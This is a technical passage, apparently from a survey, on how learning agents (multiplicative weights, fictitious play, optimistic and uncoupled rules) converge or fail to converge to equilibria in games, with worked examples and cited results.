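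The agent usually chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to $e^{y_s}$, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps testing them all. In round $t$, a payoff from round $\tau$ has weight about $(\tau/t)^\beta$. With $\beta = 8$, a payoff from round $t/2$ counts about 1/256 as much as a new one.

To see how much this helps, suppose a strategy falls behind by $D$ points a round for $s$ rounds and then gains 1 point a round. If all rounds count equally, it catches up at round $s(1 + D)$. With discounting, it catches up at the round $t$ for which

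$$D\, s^{\beta+1} \approx t^{\beta+1} - s^{\beta+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \approx s\,(1+D)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Without discounting, each change takes 13 times as long to arrive as the previous one when $D = 12$. Discounting with $\beta = 8$ reduces this factor to 1.33, so over eight changes the total time grows by a factor of about 10 instead of about 800 million.

The proof for Exp3-DH gives a factor of the same form, $(1 + 8/\Delta)^{1/(1+\beta)}$, where Δ is the smallest payoff gap between a dominated strategy and the one that dominates it. If β is about as large as the number of elimination rounds, the product of these factors is at most about $1 + 8/\Delta$. An agent that doesn't know the number of rounds can set β to the total number of strategies. Wu and colleagues prove that if all agents use Exp3-DH, the time they need to make every iteratively dominated strategy rare grows only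 polynomially with the size of the game and $1/\Delta$, even if payoffs are noisy.

In simulations of the diamond-in-the-rough game with 20 strategies, Exp3-DH got much further through the 38 elimination rounds than five other learning algorithms, which completed only five or six in 100 million rounds of play. It was also faster in a market for lemons with 50 or 200 sellers. One of the other algorithms also gave recent payoffs more weight, so an agent has to discount old payoffs at the right rate.

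This speed is guaranteed only if every agent uses Exp3-DH, and Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithm has no regret guarantee. Even if the agents play only strategies that survive elimination, their average play may not be an equilibrium of any kind.

### How many samples does it take?

Wang and colleagues found a faster method. The players start with any combination of strategies. Each player in turn tries all their own strategies several times while the others keep theirs fixed, and notes the best one. Everyone then switches to their best strategy, and the process repeats. A best response to strategies that survive $k$ rounds of elimination survives at least $k + 1$ rounds. If elimination takes $L$ rounds, then after $L$ repetitions every player has a strategy that survives them all.

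In the diamond in the rough game with $K = 5$ and no noise, one trial of each strategy is enough. Each repetition takes 10 plays, and eight repetitions lead both players to 5, for a total of 80 plays, compared with 95 million for fictitious play. But this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because its players coordinate their experiments and none of them tries to earn much while learning.

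The method also provides a starting point for versions of multiplicative weights that find equilibria containing only surviving strategies. The table shows how many plays each task requires with bandit feedback, for $N$ players with at most $A$ strategies each. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Δ is the smallest gap that counts as dominance, and ε is the most a player may gain by deviating from the equilibrium.

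| Task | Number of plays |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a given strategy survives | At least $A^{N-1}/\Delta^2$ |
| Find one combination of surviving strategies | $LNA/\Delta^2$ |
| Find a coarse correlated equilibrium of surviving strategies | $LNA/\Delta^2 + NA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Find a correlated equilibrium of surviving strategies | $LNA/\Delta^2 + NA^2/\min(\varepsilon^2, \Delta^2)$ |

Deciding whether a strategy survives takes so many plays because the answer may depend on any combination of the other players' choices. With 10 players and five strategies each, there are nearly two million combinations, while $NA$ is only 50. The faster methods avoid this by looking for some strategies that survive, without classifying them all. When $L$ is small, no method can find a combination of surviving strategies with substantially fewer plays than these methods need.

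In 2026, Piliouras and colleagues still cited Exp3-DH and the algorithms of Wang and colleagues as the specialized methods for learning to avoid dominated strategies.

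## In which games do learning agents reach a Nash equilibrium?

Agents that complete iterated elimination in a dominance-solvable game reach its only Nash equilibrium. Most games aren't dominance-solvable, but agents can reach equilibrium by other means in two large classes of games: potential games and two-player zero-sum games.

### Potential games

A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy.

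Suppose four drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and road B takes 15 minutes plus 5 for each car on it. The potential is the sum, over both roads, of the travel times with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the number on that road. If all four drivers take road A, the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. A driver who moves to road B cuts their trip from 40 minutes to 20, and the potential falls to 80. A second driver who moves saves 5 minutes, and the potential falls to 75. Nobody can now save time by moving alone, since either road would take 30 minutes with one more car.

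In every finite potential game, players who change strategies one at a time, each raising their own payoff, must eventually stop. Each change moves the potential in the same direction, so the players never return to an earlier combination of strategies, and there are only finitely many combinations. They stop when no player can improve alone, which means they are at a pure Nash equilibrium.

This argument relies on players moving one at a time. If all four drivers leave road A together, road B takes 35 minutes and an empty road A would take 10, so all four have reason to go back. Learning agents adjust simultaneously, so whether they converge depends on how they adjust. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies games like this one, where costs depend on how many players use each resource. It proves that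 agents reach an exact Nash equilibrium if they multiply each strategy's probability by one minus a small constant times its cost, and then rescale. With the exponential form of the rule, agents can cycle or behave chaotically.

For example, suppose two drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes one minute per car on it. Both drivers use the exponential form with a learning rate of 8 and start with a probability of about 98% of choosing the first road. In the next round, both choose the second road with about 98% probability, and they keep alternating in this way forever. With a learning rate below 4, two drivers who start with the same probability of choosing the first road both settle on choosing each road with probability one half.

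Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play also converges in potential games, but it can be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-player games with identical payoffs and a single Nash equilibrium where fictitious play takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of strategies to converge, however the players break ties. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) gives similar bounds for regularized learning rules, which include multiplicative weights.

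### Average play in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low external regret on both sides is enough to bring average play close to equilibrium. Let $u(x, y)$ be Row's payoff, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the players' average strategies over $T$ rounds, and $\bar u$ Row's average payoff. Column's average payoff is $-\bar u$. Their regrets per round are

$$\frac{R_{\text{Row}}}{T} = \max_x u(x, \bar y) - \bar u, \qquad \frac{R_{\text{Col}}}{T} = \bar u - \min_y u(\bar x, y).$$

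When we add these, $\bar u$ cancels:

$$\frac{R_{\text{Row}} + R_{\text{Col}}}{T} = \max_x u(x, \bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x, y).$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from $(\bar x, \bar y)$. If each player's regret is at most ε per round, the average strategies therefore form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. With 100 strategies per player, payoffs that vary by at most 1, and 10,000 rounds, the earlier bound for multiplicative weights is 0.043 per player, so the gap is at most 0.086.

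The proof needs the zero-sum condition because the average payoffs would not cancel without it. It also concerns each player's frequencies separately, so it doesn't rule out correlated play, as when the rock-paper-scissors players always make the same move as each other.

### Why current play circles the equilibrium

The same agents may never come close to equilibrium in their current play. Let Row and Column play matching pennies with multiplicative weights, and suppose that each sees the other's probabilities. Write $x$ and $y$ for their probabilities of Heads. In continuous time, the rule becomes the replicator dynamic:

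$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(2-4x).$$

The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant over time because the terms in its derivative cancel. It reaches its maximum of 1/16 only at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half. Agents that start anywhere else keep a smaller product, so they circle the equilibrium forever.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that continuous-time regularized learning has a conserved quantity of this kind in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. The paper uses it to prove that play is recurrent, so from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This remains true if the agents use different penalties, or if many agents play zero-sum games with their neighbors in a network. When no equilibrium uses certain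 strategies, the probability of playing them falls to zero and the agents cycle among the rest. Current play can converge only if the game's equilibrium is unique and pure.

Agents that update in separate rounds do worse than circle. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of Row's and Column's odds of Heads, which are zero at the equilibrium. Close to it, one round with learning rate η changes them to approximately

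$$a' = a + \eta b, \qquad b' = b - \eta a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a'^2 + b'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(a^2 + b^2).$$

Each update is a step along the tangent to a circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 140 rounds. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from fully mixed equilibria and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. They extended the result to other regularized rules, and to agents whose learning rates differ or decrease over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that the round-by-round rule behaves differently from its continuous version at any constant learning rate, and reported that researchers had expected the two to behave alike.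 *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that in almost all zero-sum games, agents using this rule don't stay within any reasonable range of a fully mixed equilibrium.

The average converges all the same. Row's log-odds rise by $\eta(4y_t - 2)$ in round $t$, so over $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} y_t - \frac12 = \frac{a_{\text{end}} - a_{\text{start}}}{4\eta T}.$$

If two agents start near equilibrium with η = 0.1, their log-odds stay below about 30 for the first 10,000 rounds, so Column's average probability of Heads over those rounds is within 0.01 of one half. Its probability in a single round still swings from almost 0 to almost 1.

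### Optimistic updates

A small change to the rule makes current play converge. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the agent counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before:

$$p_{t+1}(s) \propto p_t(s)\, e^{\eta\,[\,2u_t(s) - u_{t-1}(s)\,]},$$

where $u_t(s)$ is what strategy $s$ would have earned in round $t$. In effect, the agent assumes that the next payoffs will resemble the last ones, acts on that forecast, and corrects the error one round later. Agents using the ordinary rule spiral outward because each reacts to where the other has just been. The forecast makes up for this delay. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now halves about every 140 rounds instead of doubling.

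In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that when players use optimistic multiplicative weights with a small enough learning rate, the players' current strategies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Optimism also makes the duality gap of their average strategies after $T$ rounds shrink in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Current play can converge very slowly, though, even with two strategies each. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, use a game in which Row pays Column these amounts, with a small positive δ:

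| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| Row plays Down | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and Column plays Left slightly less than half the time. Both agents begin at one half. Right earns more at first, so Column moves towards it, and Row moves towards Up to avoid losing 1. Once Row nearly always plays Up, Left earns Column only δ more than Right, so Column drifts back slowly. Meanwhile, Up's lead over Down keeps growing. Row should play Down more often once Column passes its equilibrium probability, but Up's lead takes so long to disappear that Column moves far beyond the equilibrium.

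As a result, the duality gap can still be large after $1/\delta$ rounds, and δ can be as small as we like. Cai and colleagues prove this for many optimistic rules that choose strategies according to total past payoffs. Optimistic gradient descent avoids the problem because it adjusts the current probabilities directly and stops at 0 or 1, so a strategy that already has probability 1 can't build up a larger lead. The duality gap then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, with a constant that depends only on the number of strategies and the range of payoffs. Giving old payoffs less weight had a similar benefit in iterated elimination, where it let Exp3-DH avoid exponential delays.

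Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, worked out how the speed of convergence depends on the game. If the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed, and its smallest probability is δ, the distance from it shrinks exponentially at a rate of about $e^{-1/\delta}$, leaving out constants. This is 0.14 when δ is 0.5 but 0.00005 when δ is 0.1. They also prove that in games with two strategies each, at least one of the first $T$ rounds has a duality gap of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ or less, whatever δ is. But in some games all the probabilities during those rounds are far from their equilibrium values, even in a round where neither player has much to gain by deviating.

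*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) instead has each agent run an ordinary learning rule in private and play the average of all the strategies the rule has produced so far. This makes the rule's average play the agent's current play.

Convergence is harder for agents with bandit feedback, who see only their own payoffs. *The Harder Path* (2026) shows that when such agents are uncoupled, their current play can converge at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ at best, and *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) presents a method that achieves this rate. Halving the gap to equilibrium then takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for average play.

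### How fast does fictitious play converge?

Fictitious play has no general regret guarantee, so the argument about average play doesn't apply to it. But Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies of the players' strategies under fictitious play approach the set of equilibria. If the players have $m$ and $n$ strategies, her proof bounds the duality gap after $t$ rounds by a multiple of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten strategies each, halving this bound takes $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ times as many rounds.

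Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with Rock and break ties in the same way, they play Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, Rock seven times, and so on. The first $n$ of these runs take $n^2$ rounds, and each run raises the leading strategy's total payoff by less than 1 on average. That total therefore grows like $\sqrt{t}$, and the gap, a per-round average, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. After 900 rounds each player has chosen Rock 280 times, Paper 300 times and Scissors 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. After 3,600 rounds it is 0.022.

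Daskalakis and Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, each player has $n$ strategies, and Row gets 1 for matching Column and 0 otherwise. Ties between best responses are common in this game, and an adversary who chooses how to break them can slow convergence to a rate of $t^{-1/n}$. Later work proved that play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game when players break ties in a fixed order, so the weaker form of the conjecture remained plausible.

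Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted that too, with a game in which each player has ten strategies and no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the strategies form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players stay in one copy for a long phase, then move to the next, and the links between the copies undo much of the progress made. A phase lasts about $t^{2/3}$ rounds, so about $t^{1/3}$ phases have occurred by round $t$. Each phase raises the leading total by about $t^{1/3}$, as though the players had just started rock-paper-scissors. The leading total is then about $t^{2/3}$, and dividing by $t$ gives a gap of about $t^{-1/3}$. The players use the tenth strategy only in the first round, to set up starting totals that prevent later ties.

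Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026) that this slowdown has no limit. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ strategies per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round. They start from rock-paper-scissors and build each game from the one before by adding strategies that interrupt play and reset the relative totals, so that another long stretch of play in the smaller game can begin. They developed the proof with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the construction in the proof assistant Lean.

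| Result | Where it applies | Gap after $t$ rounds | Times as many rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's proof | All zero-sum games | At most about $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ | 262,144 with ten strategies each |
| Karlin's conjecture | Supposedly all zero-sum games | At most about $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| Daskalakis and Pan | Matching game, adversarial ties | $t^{-1/n}$ | 1,024 with ten strategies each |
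| Wang | One game with ten strategies each | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 |
| Abernethy and colleagues | A game for every $k$ | $t^{-1/k}$ | 256 for $k = 8$, with 76 strategies each |

It is still unknown how slow the worst game of a given size can be without ties, and which games have Karlin's rate.

Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can change the weights in fictitious play. Ordinarily, the choice in round $t$ has weight $1/t$ in the average. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight that minimizes the duality gap, and prove that the gap then shrinks like $1/T$, with a constant that depends on the game. They require a minimum weight because the method can otherwise get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with Rock, the best first step is to one-third Rock and two-thirds Paper. Paper and Scissors are then equally good responses,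 and if the players break the tie in favor of Paper, any further step would increase the gap.

### Approaching equilibrium without settling down

Robinson's theorem concerns the set of equilibria, and when that set contains more than one point, the frequencies may keep moving around in it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives this example, with Row's payoffs:

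| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Column always plays Right in equilibrium, and Row can play Up with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While Row's frequency of Up is in this range, Right is Column's best response. Up and Down give Row the same payoff against Right, so playing against Right doesn't change which strategy has the higher total payoff. Row therefore repeats that strategy until the frequency of Up leaves the range. Column then switches to Left or Middle until Row's other strategy has the higher total, and the frequency of Up moves back in the other direction.

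To go from 1/4 to 3/4, Row must play Up for about twice as many rounds as it has played so far, so the swings become longer without becoming smaller. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can stop the swings if Row starts without prior counts. The theorem covers every zero-sum game without strictly dominated strategies in which Row's equilibria all use every strategy and together fill a region of positive size. A calculation set to stop when the frequencies settle would run forever, although an observer could see from the duality gap that play was close to equilibrium.

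### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum and potential games, even average play can stay away from equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964, a game with three strategies for each player. In one version, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing if they draw. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, which gives them an expected payoff of 1 each.

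Suppose both players use fictitious play without initial counts, and each keeps the current move when another would do equally well. If Row starts with Rock and Column with Paper, Row soon switches to Scissors to beat Paper, then Column switches to Rock to beat Scissors, and so on.

| Row | Column | Winner | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Column | 1 |
| Scissors | Paper | Row | 2–4 |
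| Scissors | Rock | Column | 5–13 |
| Paper | Rock | Row | 14–37 |
| Paper | Scissors | Column | 38–100 |
| Rock | Scissors | Row | 101–262 |
| Rock | Paper | Column | 263–676 |

Each run lasts about two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest run always has a large effect on the averages. Column has played Scissors 86% of the time by round 262, but Paper 62% of the time by round 676. In rock-paper-scissors with ordinary payoffs, each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, and the runs' effect on the averages fades.

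The players never draw, so they share 3 points every round. By round 262, Row has averaged 1.72 points and Column 1.28, both more than they would have averaged in equilibrium.

### Why learning favors strict equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching to any other strategy. All strict equilibria are pure, because a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the strategies they use.

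In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag with probability $q$ earns $1 + 3q$ on average from the stag and 3 from the hare. If both start out hunting the stag with probability above 2/3, the stag earns more, so both raise that probability. This increases the stag's payoff further, and they end up hunting the stag. If both start below 2/3, they end up hunting hares. Both outcomes are strict equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, both hunt the stag with probability exactly 2/3, and a small change in either direction leads them away from it.

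Under regularized learning, an equilibrium can be stable and attract all nearby play only if it is strict. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved this in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* for all games except some with coincidental ties. Earlier work had proved the converse, that strict equilibria are stable and attract all nearby play.

Their proof starts with each strategy's score, the total payoff it would have earned so far. The rate at which a score grows depends on what the other players are doing, but not on the player's own scores. A cloud of slightly different starting scores around a fully mixed equilibrium can therefore rotate, bend and stretch, but its volume never changes. The equilibrium cannot attract all nearby play, because the cloud would then have to shrink to a point. In matching pennies the cloud rotates, and in the stag hunt it stretches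 in one direction and narrows in another.

The proof is for continuous time. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) obtains the same division for agents that have only partial information about their payoffs. These agents converge to a nearby strict equilibrium with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to one, and no other equilibrium attracts them in this way. Optimistic agents can still reach a mixed equilibrium in a zero-sum game because they also respond to the latest change in their payoffs, which the volume argument doesn't account for.

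A strict equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. For example, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so it attracts these agents even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

### Which mixed equilibria can agents learn?

In both matching pennies and the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium does not attract nearby play. But agents stay near it in matching pennies and move away from it in the stag hunt, a difference the volume argument does not capture. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) uses this difference to identify mixed equilibria that agents can learn.

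Near a fully mixed equilibrium, a small disturbance combines several basic patterns of movement, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. These rates add up to zero, so if one pattern shrinks, another must grow. Play can remain nearby only if all the rates are zero and the agents circle the equilibrium. An equilibrium is uniformly stable, as So and Ma define it, if the rates remain zero however the players scale and combine their adjustments, as long as each player moves in a direction that raises their own payoff.

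They then consider agents that move a small part of the way towards a smoothed best response in each round:

$$x(t) = (1-\eta)\,x(t-1) + \eta\,\Phi_\beta(x(t-1)).$$

Here $\Phi_\beta$ maximizes the payoff minus β times a penalty for concentrating probability on a few strategies. If every point near the equilibrium is uniformly stable, the agents converge to a close approximation of it for any choice of penalty, as long as η is small enough. A smaller β improves the approximation but requires a smaller η, and overall the distance from the equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$. If the equilibrium itself isn't uniformly stable, for some penalties the approximations become unstable as β shrinks, whatever the value of η.

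So and Ma also prove that when all points near a mixed equilibrium are uniformly stable, no small joint change can benefit everyone. In measuring benefit, they ignore the part of each player's payoff that the player's own choice can't affect, since learning agents don't respond to it. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both gain. In the Battle of the Sexes, both gain if they both move slightly towards football, so the mixed equilibrium doesn't meet this condition. The equilibrium of Shapley's game doesn't meet it either, and there the players did better by cycling than they would have in equilibrium.

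This result partly answers the objection that learning agents don't reach mixed equilibria. Agents can learn some mixed equilibria, and players have a common interest in avoiding many of the others. But the convergence is only local, so the result doesn't establish whether agents that start far from a learnable equilibrium will ever get close enough to converge to it.

### What preferences alone can predict

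When agents don't settle on one combination of strategies, we can still ask which combinations they end up moving among. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study how much of the answer depends only on which outcomes each player prefers, not on how strongly. They represent a game as a graph with a point for each combination of pure strategies. An arrow leads from one point to another if a single player can make that change by switching strategy and be at least as well off.

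If a set of mixed strategy combinations attracts all nearby play under rules such as the replicator dynamic, no arrow leads out of the pure combinations it contains. The converse also holds when the set comes from restricting each player to some of their strategies, as we saw with sets that are closed under better replies. In weakly acyclic games, which include potential games, some path of improvements leads from every combination to a pure equilibrium. If a weakly acyclic game has no ties, its smallest attracting sets are exactly its strict equilibria. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result that almost all games with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic when there are many players with few strategies each.

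Whether play stays near other sets can depend on the size of the payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues describe a game with three players and two strategies each in which no arrow leaves a certain set of combinations of pure strategies, but play that starts near the set can still drift away. The arrows show which strategy gives a player the higher payoff only when everyone else plays a pure strategy. When the other two players randomize, the third compares average payoffs, and a large gain in one case can outweigh a small loss in another.

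They therefore propose a test that uses the payoffs themselves. It compares a combination inside the set with one outside it, adding up the gains and losses when each player in turn switches alone to their part of the outside combination. If the total is negative for every such pair, the set attracts nearby play. Under the replicator dynamic, totals may also be zero, provided that no arrow leads out of the set.

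The six combinations without a draw in Shapley's game pass this second version of the test. For example, if Row plays Rock and Column plays Scissors, Row would lose 1 by switching to Paper and Column would gain 1 by the same switch, for a total of zero. Play that starts nearby therefore approaches the region without draws, but not the equilibrium.

Abbadi and colleagues also show four games that have identical arrows and differ in a single payoff, but in which agents end up in different regions. The numbers someone chooses when turning a ranking of outcomes into rewards can therefore change what agents learn to do, even if the ranking stays the same.

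## Why is no learning rule known to reach Nash equilibrium in every game?

Learning agents reach equilibrium in potential games and two-player zero-sum games, but in other games, such as Shapley's, they can cycle forever. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that, after more than seventy years of proposals, no known deterministic rule is both quick to compute at every step and certain to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Some randomized rules find equilibria, but they may need an exponentially long search.

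Three kinds of results help explain why no learning rule is known to reach Nash equilibrium in every game. Players who don't know each other's payoffs lack information they need. In some games, the equilibria form a shape that no continuous rule can converge to uniformly. And finding an equilibrium may take too much computation, even for someone who knows the whole game.

### What uncoupled players can't tell apart

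Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game with a unique Nash equilibrium. In the rules they consider, a player's mixed strategy changes at a rate that depends only on everyone's current mixed strategies and that player's own payoffs.

Their example has three players, but matching pennies shows the idea too. Let $x$ and $y$ be Row's and Column's probabilities of Heads. Suppose Column wins 2 instead of 1 when Row shows Heads and Column shows Tails. Column is then indifferent when $1 - 2x = 3x - 1$, so Row's equilibrium probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Column's equilibrium probability stays at 0.5 because it depends only on Row's payoffs.

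If a rule converges in the changed game, both players must stay still at that game's equilibrium, so Row must stay still when $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.5$. But Row can't see Column's payoffs, and Row's own payoffs are the same in both games. Row must therefore also stay still at this point in ordinary matching pennies, where it isn't an equilibrium. We could change Column's payoffs to move Row's equilibrium probability to any other value near 0.5. So in ordinary matching pennies, Row never moves while $y = 0.5$, and by the same argument Column never moves while $x = 0.5$.

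Close to the equilibrium, each player's movement therefore depends only on how far the other player is from one half:

$$\dot x \approx \alpha\,(y - \tfrac12), \qquad \dot y \approx \beta\,(x - \tfrac12).$$

A small disturbance combines two patterns of movement, which grow at the rates $\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$ and $-\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$. If α and β have the same sign, one pattern grows and carries the players away. If the signs differ, the rates are imaginary numbers and the players circle, as they do under the replicator dynamic. For disturbances to die out exponentially, both rates would need to be negative, but they add up to zero. (The argument leaves open borderline cases where a disturbance shrinks more slowly than that.)

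The theorem covers only rules in which the next move depends on current play alone. Optimistic multiplicative weights is uncoupled and still reaches the equilibrium of matching pennies, because its next move also depends on the previous round's payoffs. In 2023, Sarah Toonsi and Jeff Shamma studied a broad family of uncoupled rules with memory. They found that for any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some rule in the family converges to it from nearby starting points, but that every rule in the family fails in some game.

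### How much players must reveal

Uncoupled players can learn about each other only by watching what the others do. In 2004, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used this to find lower bounds on how long learning takes. If the players must exchange many bits of information to find an equilibrium, and each round reveals only a few, they need many rounds.

For example, suppose two players each have 1,000 main strategies and two reserve strategies. Each player has a private list of combinations of main strategies. When both use main strategies, a player gets 2 if the combination is on their list and 0 otherwise. A player who uses a reserve strategy against a main one gets 1, and the other player gets 0. When both use reserve strategies, they play matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

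A player who is getting 0 can always switch to a reserve strategy that earns 1. The only pure equilibria are therefore combinations on both lists, where both players get 2. To find out whether there are any, the players have to compare two lists that cover a million combinations. If they don't randomize, they have to exchange at least a million bits in the worst case. Each round reveals about 10 bits per player, so any deterministic uncoupled rule needs more than 50,000 rounds in some of these games.

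The problem gets much worse with many players. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that the number of bits the players must reveal to find a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two strategies. Each player then reveals only one bit per round, so the number of rounds can grow exponentially too. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later result by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein, who proved an exponential lower bound for approximate equilibria. The bound holds even if the players can randomize and even if a small fraction of them could still gain a lot by deviating.

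### Equilibria that form a loop

These arguments don't apply to players who know everyone's payoffs. But in 2023, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved that even for such players, there is a game with three strategies per player in which no continuous rule converges to the equilibria in a certain strong sense.

A game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986 shows how this can happen:

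| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

T is always a best response for Row. M is equally good only if Column never plays L, and B only if Column never plays R. L is always a best response for Column. C is equally good only if Row never plays T, and R only if Row never plays B.

These conditions determine all the equilibria. Six are pure, and each is connected to the next by a line of mixed equilibria. For example, Row can play T while Column mixes L and R in any proportion, which gives the line from (T, L) to (T, R). The lines continue through (M, R), (M, C), (B, C) and (B, L) and back to (T, L), so the equilibria form a closed loop.

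The set of all mixed strategy combinations has no holes. A continuous rule that drew every point steadily towards the loop and left the loop in place would gradually shrink the whole set onto the loop. This is impossible for the same reason that we can't shrink a rubber disk onto its rim without tearing it.

Biggar and colleagues have two reservations about the 2023 theorem. One is that its game is degenerate. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it uses. In the game above, all three rows are best responses to C, which is a single pure strategy. Degeneracy requires payoffs to coincide exactly, so almost all games are non-degenerate.

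Their other reservation is about how the theorem defines convergence. The definition requires a Lyapunov function, a number that keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium and that is the same at all equilibria connected to each other. A rule that always goes to (T, L) doesn't qualify, even though it reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, because it treats (T, L) differently from the other equilibria on the loop.

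Milionis and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't depend on exact ties. For a set of games of positive size, no rule can settle on the whole set of sufficiently close approximate equilibria. But this version also requires a rule to converge to an entire set, when players might be satisfied with reaching a single equilibrium.

### Heading straight for an equilibrium

Convergent rules exist if we drop the strong definition. Biggar and colleagues describe two families for non-degenerate games. In Type 1, someone picks one of the game's equilibria in advance, and play moves towards it in a straight line from wherever it starts. Hart and Mas-Colell used essentially the same rule to illustrate what uncoupled players can't do, since choosing the equilibrium requires knowing everyone's payoffs.

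Type 2 uses the fact that every non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. It divides the set of mixed strategy combinations into regions that each contain one equilibrium, and every second region is a boundary with one dimension fewer than its neighbors. In the stag hunt, for instance, we could draw a line through the mixed equilibrium. Play starting on one side goes to the stag equilibrium, play starting on the other side goes to the hare equilibrium, and play starting on the line goes to the mixed one.

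Neither family describes learning in the ordinary sense, because the players have to know an equilibrium before they can move towards it. Biggar and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is therefore the computational difficulty of finding an equilibrium.

### Following a path to its other end

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists compare this problem with a puzzle called End-of-a-Line. The puzzle has a huge number of points, some of them joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. We know one point where a line starts, and we have to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

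With eight points numbered 0 to 7, the arrows might lead from 0 to 5 to 3 to 6, from 2 to 7, and around a loop between 1 and 4. If we know that 0 is a starting point, 6, 2 and 7 are all correct answers. There is always at least one correct answer, because the line that starts at 0 has to end somewhere.

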